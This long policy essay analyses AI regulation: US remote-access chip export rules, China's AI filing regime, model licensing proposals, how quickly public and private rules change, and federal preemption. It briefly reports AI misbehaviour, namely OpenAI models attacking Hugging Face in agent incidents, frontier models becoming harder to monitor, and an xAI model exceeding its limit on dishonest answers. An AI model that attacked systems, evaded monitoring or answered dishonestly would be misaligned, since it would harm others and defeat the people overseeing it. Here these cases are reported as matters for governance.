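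The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch power over exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out a chip is a service, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In 2023, BIS wrote that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing power and was still considering how to respond, which suggests it did not think its existing rules covered such rentals.

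Congress also seemed to think that BIS needed new powers. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and its sponsor, Michael Lawler, had argued that controls on physical exports did not reach remote access. BIS supported the bill but issued the rule without waiting for it to become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

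BIS can reply that it regulates the hardware. A supplier needs a licence to ship a chip for a prohibited use, and export law has long considered how a buyer will use an item. This argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for the Malaysian operator, whose chips arrived lawfully and who has only taken on another customer. Calling that a "transfer" stretches the word, since the operator still owns the same chips.

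BIS's claim about the past is even harder to defend. It says its 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" in an embargoed country always covered data centres that mainly served such an entity, and it advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. A company that relied on BIS's published advice about cloud services could reasonably object that it had no warning. But a data centre built almost entirely for one Chinese customer looks much more like an indirect purchase than ordinary cloud computing does.

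BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Treasury Secretary had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that is under criminal investigation over chip exports and says its business is lawful. Commerce held the legal power to amend the chip rules throughout, but it did not decide what this amendment would contain.

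### Rules that bind before the public has commented

A US agency ordinarily publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, responds to the main ones and only then issues a binding rule. An interim final rule takes effect before the agency collects comments, and the agency may revise the text in response to them. BIS used this procedure for the chip controls of October 2023, the Diffusion Rule and the remote access rule. Comments on the remote access rule are due by 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect.

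BIS may issue export controls without public notice and comment because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the general law requiring them. That law also has an exception for military and foreign affairs. The practical reason for skipping these steps is that advance notice would let buyers stock up. If BIS had proposed its limit on rented computing power in the summer, data centres could have filled their racks and signed long contracts before it applied.

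Later comments can still change a rule. BIS drew on responses to its October 2022 controls when it rewrote them a year later, but exporters had to obey the original text in the meantime. Under the remote access rule, existing data centres need a licence within 90 days for "significant" computing power. The rule does not define "significant", although BIS apparently means the 12 million limit. Data centre operators would probably have raised this question during an ordinary comment period, and they now have to plan without knowing whether that limit applies.

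The same Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual form of court review. A company could still argue that BIS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but it would have fewer grounds for going to court than most regulated businesses have. Because the process is fast and court review is weak, an administration can tighten controls quickly and the next one can loosen them just as fast.

### China's filing system for generative AI

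China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from anyone who offers the public in China a generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Most general chatbots fit this description. The Measures do not apply to research or internal use of a service that the company does not offer to the public.

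The provider first assesses its own service. Under a technical document of February 2024, which lists 31 risks, providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions. In one test, the provider asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also check samples of its training data and show that the model refuses questions it should refuse without refusing too many harmless ones. The provider submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. That office reviews them and may run its own tests on the model before passing the application to the national office, which publishes the names of the services it accepts.

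In practice, this procedure works as a licence for public release, although its legal name, "filing", sounds like notification. A provider waits for acceptance before it launches, and the regulator can keep asking for changes. A company that builds an application on a model that has already passed usually needs only a lighter local registration.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing. China has therefore shown that a government can review hundreds of AI services without halting the industry, but not that such a review catches catastrophic dangers. Much of the assessment concerns political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, which officials can judge by reading answers. It is much harder to test whether a model could help design a pathogen or escape its developer's controls. The procedure also does not cover models that developers keep internal.

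### American proposals to license models

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models. Applicants would have had to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

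The same senators proposed a narrower bill in September 2025. It would have forbidden developers to deploy an advanced system unless they took part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill did not require a good test result for release. This requirement is weaker than a full licence but stronger than the voluntary access that the White House arranged in June 2026.

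Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Recent ones tend to leave developers free to release models but give government a way to stop them afterwards, such as the shutdown orders proposed in California or the court-ordered halts in Anthropic's draft bill. A licence makes a developer wait until it can show that its model is safe, while a shutdown power leaves the model available until officials have enough evidence against it.

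### The case for a model licence, premise by premise

The case for licensing frontier models depends on four premises: that severe danger can be foreseen before release, that tests can detect it, that a regulator can judge the tests, and that the delay does less harm than it prevents. If these are true, requiring permission before release is better than punishing a developer afterwards, because no fine can reverse a mass-casualty attack and a bankrupt company cannot compensate the victims.

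The kinds of harm that models could cause are partly foreseeable, but that does not mean anyone can predict when they will occur. Developers' own frameworks name the main dangers, and OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity before releasing it. A licence for public release would not have covered the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A licence for training might have, but officials would have to decide whether to grant it before there was a finished model to examine. They would have to base their decision on the planned compute, the developer's security and its past conduct.

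Tests find a dangerous ability more reliably than they rule one out. A working attack on a well-protected system shows that the model has the ability, but if the model fails, the tester may have prompted it badly, or users may later succeed with better tools or more computing power. A licence could then make a dangerous model look officially safe. Supporters of licensing can reply that the authority could attach conditions and withdraw the licence when new evidence appears. That works while the model is only on the developer's servers, but nobody can recall the copies once the developer has published the model's weights.

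Wrongly refusing harmless models is also a problem when few models are dangerous. Suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but also fails 10% of harmless ones. Out of 50 models, the test would on average fail 0.9 dangerous ones and 4.9 harmless ones, so about five of every six refusals would be mistakes. A second, more careful examination could correct many of them but would take more time and staff.

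BIS can calculate a chip's TPP from its data sheet in a minute, but no comparable number exists for how dangerous a model is. Even METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold for automated research. A regulator would face the same uncertainty and still have to grant or refuse a licence. It could hire specialists, and CAISI already tests models for the US government, but many of the people with the right skills work for the developers.

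Critics also fear that large developers would shape the licence to suit themselves. If the regulator copied its tests from the leading companies' frameworks, every other company would have to adopt practices that the leaders can easily afford. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, but a new competitor would still need a licence just as it reached the frontier. The objection has some merit against OpenAI's 2023 proposal, but a company's argument can be right even if the company would benefit. If self-interest were enough to dismiss an argument, it would also rule out the arguments of companies that oppose licences because they want to release sooner.

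The last premise is a comparison of costs. A review is worthwhile if:

probability of severe harm × chance that the review prevents it × size of the harm > months of delay × cost per month

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing severe harm, a review has a 50% chance of preventing it, and each month of delay costs society $10 million. If the harm would be $1 billion, the review saves an expected $5 million, which justifies only two weeks of delay. If the harm would be $100 billion, the review saves an expected $500 million, which justifies more than four years. These figures are invented and the real ones are unknown, but the example shows why people who agree about the tests can still disagree about licences. Their answer depends mostly on how likely they think the worst outcomes are.

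The effects of delaying a release are also uncertain. A model that finds security flaws can help defenders repair them, so holding it back may leave some systems exposed for longer. If a foreign competitor releases a similar model without waiting, the delay may prevent little of the harm. Yet OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused new releases in 2026, at their own expense and with no licence requiring it. Both companies evidently thought the premise was true for some models.

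## Which rules change slowly and which quickly

The date a rule changed can mean at least three things: the day its author adopted new wording, the day people had to comply, or the day an authority began to act against those who did not. The EU's duties for general-purpose models became law in August 2024, applied a year later and became enforceable a year after that.

### The Diffusion Rule's dates

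The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's abandoned system of worldwide chip licences, took effect on 13 January 2025, and most of its duties were due to apply from 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce them. Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported that the department had rescinded the rule, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, until BIS repealed it in November 2026. The repeal document, as quoted by The Vanguard USA (2026), described the rule as one that "has never been enforced".

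Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. Commerce replied that it had only begun the repeal process and was telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO agreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), its decision of 12 May, that the planned repeal was not yet final, since Commerce had taken none of the further steps. But GAO found that the order not to enforce was final. The order covered every exporter and in practice suspended their licensing duties, so it counted as a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect.

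The decision did not bring the licences back. Congress can disapprove a submitted rule only if the president signs the resolution or Congress overrides his veto, and President Trump was unlikely to sign one against his own administration's policy. Exporters could break a valid rule because the agency that wrote it had said it would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned them that the government has five years to bring a case. An export from June 2025 could in principle have led to a case in 2030, under another president, although the exporter could have argued that it relied on the press release.

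The Diffusion Rule had also moved an older licence requirement, for companies with headquarters or parent companies in embargoed countries, to a different part of the regulations. After BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether that requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The 18 months probably passed because the administration could not agree on a replacement. Procedure does not explain them, because BIS can repeal an export rule as quickly as it can issue one. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

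### Seven intervals

The table measures the time from the first public text of a proposal to its legal effect, except where the notes below explain otherwise.

| Rule | Start | End | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (President Biden's order on AI) | Signature, 30 October 2023 | Same day | 0 days |
| Anthropic's safety framework, version 3.0 | Publication, 24 February 2026 | Same day | 0 days |
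| Export rule on remote access to chips | Release, 16 November 2026 | Publication in the Federal Register, 19 November 2026 | 3 days |
| EU Omnibus | Commission proposal, 19 November 2025 | Entry into force, 27 July 2026 | 250 days |
| EN 18286, the AI quality management standard | Public enquiry on the draft, 30 October 2025 | Effect as a harmonised standard, 14 October 2026 | 349 days |
| California's S.B. 53 | Introduction, January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | About 12 months |
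| Council of Europe AI convention | Adoption, 17 May 2024 | Not in force by late October 2026 | More than 29 months |

Several of these counts depend on which start and end dates are used. An executive order needs no public proposal, so its count starts at signature, but Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting duty on developers. Anthropic's policy has no legal effect of its own, so its count ends when the policy took effect inside the company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) dates the release of the export rule to 16 November, while WilmerHale dates it a day earlier, which would make the interval four days. S.B. 53 did not contain its central provision, the duty to publish a safety framework, until July 2025, so developers had about six months' notice of it.

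The choice of starting date matters most for EN 18286. It took about 41 months from the Commission's request, but it took slightly less time than S.B. 53 if measured from the standard's public draft.

The table measures how much warning the public received, which matters to anyone who wants to object, but it makes secretive rule-makers look faster than they are. Changes listed at zero days still took work beforehand. Anthropic drafted version 3.0 in private, and BIS had been considering what to do about rented computing power since 2023.

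### How the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act took more than three years to pass, but the EU amended it in eight months. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, as part of a larger package to simplify digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The final regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

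Without the postponement, most of the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August. EU legislation normally takes effect on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August. Lawmakers therefore shortened the wait to three days, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes, and the postponement took effect six days before the duties were due to start.

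Mondaq (2026) reports a new timetable meant to leave time to finish the delayed standards. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and law enforcement now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for AI safety components in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The postponement has some lasting effects because the high-risk duties cover a system already in service on the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring system that a company introduces in mid-2027 could stay exempt for years if the company leaves the design largely unchanged. If the duties had started in August 2026, the same system would have had to comply from its first day.

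The Omnibus also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply. The EU can evidently pass a new prohibition within about a year when Parliament and the member states both want it.

### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. Those states, the EU and 11 other countries drew up the text over two years, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention requires parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was not written to control catastrophic risks from frontier models.

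Twenty-one parties, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention enters into force only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a three-month waiting period. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists a single ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

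The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from member states. Fifteen of the signatories are member states. Even if four of them had ratified in mid-December 2026, the convention would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

The EU's own ratification required the consent of the European Parliament, which approved it by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. Ratification probably changed little for developers, because each party decides how to cover private companies, and the EU declared that it would do this through the AI Act, which already binds them.

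### Are private rules faster than public ones?

Private rules do not always change faster than government rules. Defenders of self-regulation often argue that companies can revise their rules as technology changes while governments cannot. Anthropic's same-day revision fits this argument, but an executive order is just as quick and an export rule nearly so. Private standards bodies, with companies supplying many of the experts, took 41 months to produce the text of EN 18286.

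The number of parties who must consent explains more of the difference in how quickly rules change. A president can sign an order alone, and a single agency can issue an export rule. Anthropic's board can approve a revision after consulting the company's trustees. S.B. 53 needed two legislative chambers and a governor, and EN 18286 needed experts to agree and then national standards bodies to vote. Each state has to ratify the convention separately, and no majority can bind the others.

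But the number of required approvals alone does not predict how quickly a rule changes. The Omnibus needed the European Parliament and a qualified majority of 27 governments, yet it moved faster than S.B. 53. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule formally needed only one agency, but it took a year and a half. Requiring more approvals gives opponents more places to stop a change, but it adds little delay when nearly everyone who must approve wants the same thing. A change that needs only one signature can still take very long if several departments must first agree on what to sign.

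Collecting comments before a rule takes effect adds fairly little time by itself. The public enquiry on EN 18286 ran for about two months in most countries, a small part of the total time. The indirect effects are larger, because the drafters have to deal with the replies and opponents get time to organise. BIS avoids both effects by collecting comments after its rules take effect.

People who have spent money in reliance on a rule usually resist changing it, and some companies that have paid to comply will want their competitors to face the same cost. Before a duty applies, however, many companies have not yet paid to comply and can save money if the duty is delayed. This may be why the United States and the EU both retreated at the last moment. Commerce abandoned the Diffusion Rule two days before most of its duties were due to apply, and the EU's Omnibus took effect six days before the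 high-risk duties were due to apply.

Regulators can also change a rule while giving people who relied on it time to adjust. BIS gave data centres that already served restricted customers 90 days to obtain a licence, and let shipments already on their way arrive under the old rules within 30 days. Safety frameworks offer no similar protection to the people who rely on them. An employee may have joined a developer because it promised to pause, or a legislator may have left a duty out of a bill because companies had already promised to do it, but neither is entitled to advance notice if the promise is withdrawn.

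These seven rules are enough to reject the simple claim that private rules change quickly and public rules change slowly. We can't use them to distinguish between these explanations statistically, because the sample is small and we chose the rules for their differences.

### Who did what after July 2026

The agent incidents of July 2026, in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, gave companies and governments the same events to respond to. The table lists what the main actors had done by the end of November and whether any rule changed as a result.

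| Date in 2026 | Actor | Act | Did a rule change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, required closer monitoring and paused some training | Internal practice changed; new framework text only promised |
| 18 September | Governor Newsom | Ordered state agencies to propose stronger rules | Yes, for the agencies; no new duty for developers |
| 29 October | OpenAI | Revised its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave | Yes, a company rule |
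| 16 November | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI | No, he relied on existing law |
| 18 November | California's agencies | Published recommendations | No |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Described its new safety reviews and restrictions | Practice changed; no revised framework |
| By 24 November | European Commission | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information | No, it used an existing power |
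| 30 November | Anthropic | Paused the general release of new advanced models | No |
| By the end of November | Congress | Had passed no law in response | No |

Companies changed their conduct first. The people in charge can start or end a pause without writing any new text. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, reported the pause and the planned rewrite together. OpenAI stopped some training at once, but three months later its long account of new practices still did not include a revised framework, even though a developer can amend its own rules in a day.

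OpenAI did revise one text in that period. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. It acknowledged that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. So the wording of a company rule, too, can change before the behaviour it is meant to produce.

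In California, the order of 18 September gave agencies until 16 November to make recommendations, which CalMatters reported could form the basis of a special legislative session. The order also set deadlines for carrying out the state's two new auditing laws, which Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives as 1 May 2027 for the criteria that verification organisations must meet and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the register of auditors. Newsom signed both laws in September, but the ideas behind them predated the events of July, since a committee had analysed one of the bills on 1 July. The order also asked experts whether the law should require developers to install a shutdown mechanism, but did not itself require one.

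*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the two companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked for information on reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. Several civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further and, if necessary, use the Act's full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

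The Commission could ask these questions because its enforcement powers had started on 2 August, under a law passed two years earlier. California's attorney general likewise used a general law on business practices that was much older than the technology. Neither could have acted in November if it had needed a new statute. When a sudden incident occurs, how fast a regulator can write new rules may therefore matter less than the powers it already has from a slower procedure.

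Congress had no comparable power over AI developers that it could quickly hand to an agency, though it may still create one. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the *Financial Times* reporting that Uuk relays. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and President Trump could veto its bills.

The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI had caused the problem and knew far more about it than any government did, so it had the means and a strong reason to act first. The incidents also coincided with the news that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity, and some of OpenAI's changes may have been a response to that news more than to the incidents.

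### The pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become expensive. Since early decisions rest on ignorance, Collingridge favoured decisions that people can easily correct, rather than simply having governments act sooner.

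Gary Marchant, an American law professor, and his co-editors applied the term "pacing problem" to the law in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant thought the problem arose because many laws assume that technology stands still, and because the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update them have become slower.

S.B. 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident is a fair example of Collingridge's dilemma. Legislators set the definition in 2025, and within a year it had largely failed to cover the most important incidents.

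A rough calculation gives a sense of the pace. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Epoch estimated, then over the 41 months that EN 18286 took it falls by a factor of:

2^(41 ÷ 8) ≈ 35

Epoch's confidence interval runs from about 8 to about 290. A compute threshold that a committee set in May 2023 would have covered a very different set of models by the time it became law.

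EN 18286, by contrast, covers how a company documents its work and assigns responsibility. It contains no such number, and its requirements go out of date slowly. The pacing problem is serious for rules that name a quantity, test or technique, but much less serious for a duty to appoint someone accountable.

### Why a slow rule can be worth having

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that a legal system fails if its rules change so often that people cannot guide their conduct by them. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. A company that had built a reporting system around the order got little use from the money it spent.

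Slow procedures also protect strict rules. When Anthropic published a new policy, its unconditional promise to pause ended that day. If the promise had been in a California statute, the company would have had to persuade a majority of both chambers in public, and its critics would have had months to reply. The delay would have been useful because competitive pressure was strong at the time.

This defence has two problems. First, a slow procedure keeps bad rules in place as well as good ones, and people remain exposed to the harm while they wait for a change. Second, it protects only the text of a rule, not how officials apply it. Fuller also required officials to follow the rules they have announced. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months, but anyone who took that to mean it was being applied would have been wrong from the first week.

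### Review dates, sunsets, delegation and emergencies

Lawmakers can make a stable rule easier to correct in several ways. The mildest is to require a scheduled review, such as the yearly review of S.B. 53's definitions. A review produces evidence and a chance to change the rule, but nobody has to act on it.

A rule with a sunset clause ends on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so its supporters have to act to keep it. A suspension can also have an end date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule on affiliates of companies on its restricted lists for one year, and the suspension was set to end on 9 November 2026 unless the bureau extended it.

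Fixed dates are less firm when the body that set them can also move them. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a 13 April deadline in one of its chip rules through a document scheduled for publication four days before the deadline. But if renewing a safety duty requires legislation, one chamber could end the duty by doing nothing, even if most legislators supported it. Sunset clauses therefore suit temporary restrictions and experiments better than protections against rare catastrophes, because people can easily mistake years without an accident for proof that the protection is unnecessary.

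Delegation lets an agency update details while the legislature keeps control of the main duties. An agency may leave such a power unused, as the Commission has with its power to change the EU's compute threshold. For machinery, however, the Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on AI safety components by 2 August 2028. Even legal deadlines may slip. The AI Act originally required guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published a draft on 19 May.

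Emergency powers are faster still. WilmerHale explains that under the November export rule, BIS can tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified items without first amending the rule. California's proposed shutdown power would apply to a single model. Officials using either power must judge correctly with little time and incomplete evidence, so the checks have to come afterwards, as they would under California's proposal.

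Unlike a single procedure for all amendments, these devices can treat tightening and loosening differently. A developer could be allowed to strengthen a safeguard immediately but required to publish any weakening a month before it takes effect, with exceptions for urgent corrections. California and the EU currently let developers weaken a safeguard first and explain the change later.

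## How compute thresholds, licences and developer frameworks fit together

A frontier developer usually faces several kinds of rule at once. A training-compute threshold determines which developers a law covers. A chip licence determines who gets the computing power. A safety framework sets out what a covered developer must test and how it must respond to the results.

Compute thresholds, chip licences and developer frameworks depend on one another, though nobody designed them as a system. Legislators chose thresholds to exempt small companies from their laws, BIS wrote chip licences mainly to keep computing power from China, and developers wrote frameworks for their own models.

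### What goes wrong when one is missing

A compute threshold alone identifies which companies a rule covers, but not what they must do. The EU AI Act requires providers of models above 10^25 FLOP to assess and reduce systemic risks, but without the Code of Practice, providers would find it hard to know how much testing is enough. Meta is roughly in this position because it has not signed the code.

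A developer may not keep to its own framework if no law requires it to. In August 2025, xAI released a coding model that exceeded the limit on dishonest answers in its framework. Critics could object, but S.B. 53 was not yet in force and no AI law required xAI to follow the framework.

Licences control how much computing power someone gets, but usually not how carefully they use it. A German laboratory can ordinarily buy 100,000 H100 chips without a US licence, and BIS will not ask how it plans to test its models. California's and the EU's framework duties do not apply to a Chinese developer that sells only in China, so of these rules, only chip controls limit it.

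### A worked case

Larkspur is a hypothetical California company with revenue of $2 billion in 2026. By January 2027, it has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s in the United States. Training took about 87 days, with each chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Larkspur sells access to the model in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice. It also runs a data centre in Malaysia with 4,000 H100s and is about to rent 1,000 of them to a Singaporean firm whose parent company is in Shanghai.

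| Rule | What triggers it | What Larkspur must do | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's S.B. 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The legislature; Larkspur can amend its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same tests | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | New York's legislature |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP and sales in the EU | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Parliament and the Council; the Commission can change the threshold |
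| EU Code of Practice | Larkspur's signature | Keep a state-of-the-art framework and send changes to the AI Office | A new drafting round, with official assessment |
| US licence for chips sent to Malaysia | A shipment of advanced chips | Nothing, but its supplier must report to BIS monthly | BIS |
| US rule on remote access | More than 12 million TPP for a Chinese-owned customer | Obtain a licence before the rental starts | BIS |
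| Larkspur's voluntary safety policy | Larkspur's own decision to adopt it | Whatever it has promised | Larkspur |

The rental amounts to 1,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 million TPP. Larkspur's American headquarters does not exempt the rental. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the exemption for American recipients covers shipments to Malaysia, whereas the remote-access rule depends on the end customer. Larkspur can therefore install all 4,000 chips without a licence but may still need one to rent out 1,000 of them.

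Larkspur also has to find out what its other customers do, because serving a Chinese company indirectly counts too. It is less clear whether BIS would add together the computing power that two unrelated Chinese companies use. Katten describes the limit as applying to a single company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. The firm also found that BIS had contradicted itself on recommender systems. The rule exempts them, but according to its preamble they need a licence after 90 days.

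The chip rules can restrict a developer whose training runs are too small to trigger the safety rules. The Singaporean firm needs the US government's permission, through Larkspur, to use its 1,000 chips. In 90 days it could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations on them, which is less than a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about 3% of California's. Neither the EU's systemic-risk duties nor California's Act would therefore require it to write a safety framework for the model it trains. Larkspur needs no licence to train on its 100,000 American chips, although their combined TPP of about 1.6 billion is more than 130 times the remote-access limit.

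A small change in the facts can remove one duty without affecting the others. If training had taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would have fallen below the Californian and New York thresholds but not the EU's. With revenue of $400 million, Larkspur would have owed California only basic model reports and incident reports. If it had rented out 700 chips instead of 1,000, it would have stayed below the remote-access limit, and its safety duties would not have changed.

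No single authority sees all of this. BIS can ask for the data centre's customer records, the AI Office receives the full safety framework, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. Suppose Larkspur also runs its own model in Malaysia, and an employee of the Singaporean firm steals the weights. Larkspur would not have needed a licence to send the weights there, because BIS has repealed that requirement. Under S.B. 53, Larkspur would have to report the theft only if it led to death or injury, so the Office of Emergency Services, which is best placed to warn other developers, might never learn of it.

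### When rules conflict

Overlapping rules conflict only when a company cannot obey one without breaking another. Larkspur can meet both New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and California's 15-day deadline by reporting within 72 hours. Keith (2026) reports an example of a conflict in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said that in online safety, some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so.

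In the United States, any law overrides a company's policy, and a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Under conflict preemption, courts will set aside a state rule if a company cannot follow it without breaking federal law, or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. This applies even if Congress did not mention state law.

Neither Washington's rules nor Brussels's take precedence over the other's. When the US directive of June 2026 barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If the directive had still applied after 2 August, when the European Commission's enforcement powers began, and European officials had demanded access to Mythos, Anthropic might have had to defy either Washington or Brussels.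 No court has authority over both, so the company would have needed an exemption from one of them.

Private contracts can conflict with licences too. If BIS refuses Larkspur's application, the company cannot lawfully supply the computing power it has promised to the Singaporean firm. Katten therefore recommends that data centres write audit, suspension and termination rights into their contracts.

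### The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. So Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off part of the funding from a federal broadband programme to any state whose AI rules were "onerous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

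Almost a year later, this effort does not appear to have produced a court ruling against any state AI law, though it may have had more effect on legislators. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which covered everyday uses such as hiring, not catastrophic risk. Colorado rewrote the law before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement, signed in May 2026, dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

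Utah's H.B. 286 was closer to S.B. 53. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it used the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had no opponents in a House committee but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

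In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. In any case, a policy statement would only set out the agency's view, which a court could reject.

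The order did not deter the larger states. New York enacted the RAISE Act the same month, and Illinois and California passed further laws on outside evaluation in 2026. The order has so far pressured states that were still deciding or willing to reconsider, but has not removed any state law on severe risk.

### A federal floor and a federal override

A federal override prevents states from imposing their own duties on a subject, even duties stricter than the federal ones. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules.

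Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Under a floor, the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but California could still adopt the 48-hour deadline that its agencies recommended in November. Under an override, California could enforce neither deadline, and it would have to persuade Congress to shorten the federal one if it thought 72 hours was too long.

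Under a floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective, which may not be obvious. A state might require reports within 48 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident. Zhu faced the same difficulty with mixed changes to safety frameworks. A court could compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole, and could get different results.

Schruers argues that the country needs one standard because differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. His association estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the association assumed rather than measured. The small-business argument is also weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws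 in general. A small business that never trains a model above 10^26 operations has no duties under S.B. 53, and the companies that train such models are among those best able to afford lawyers.

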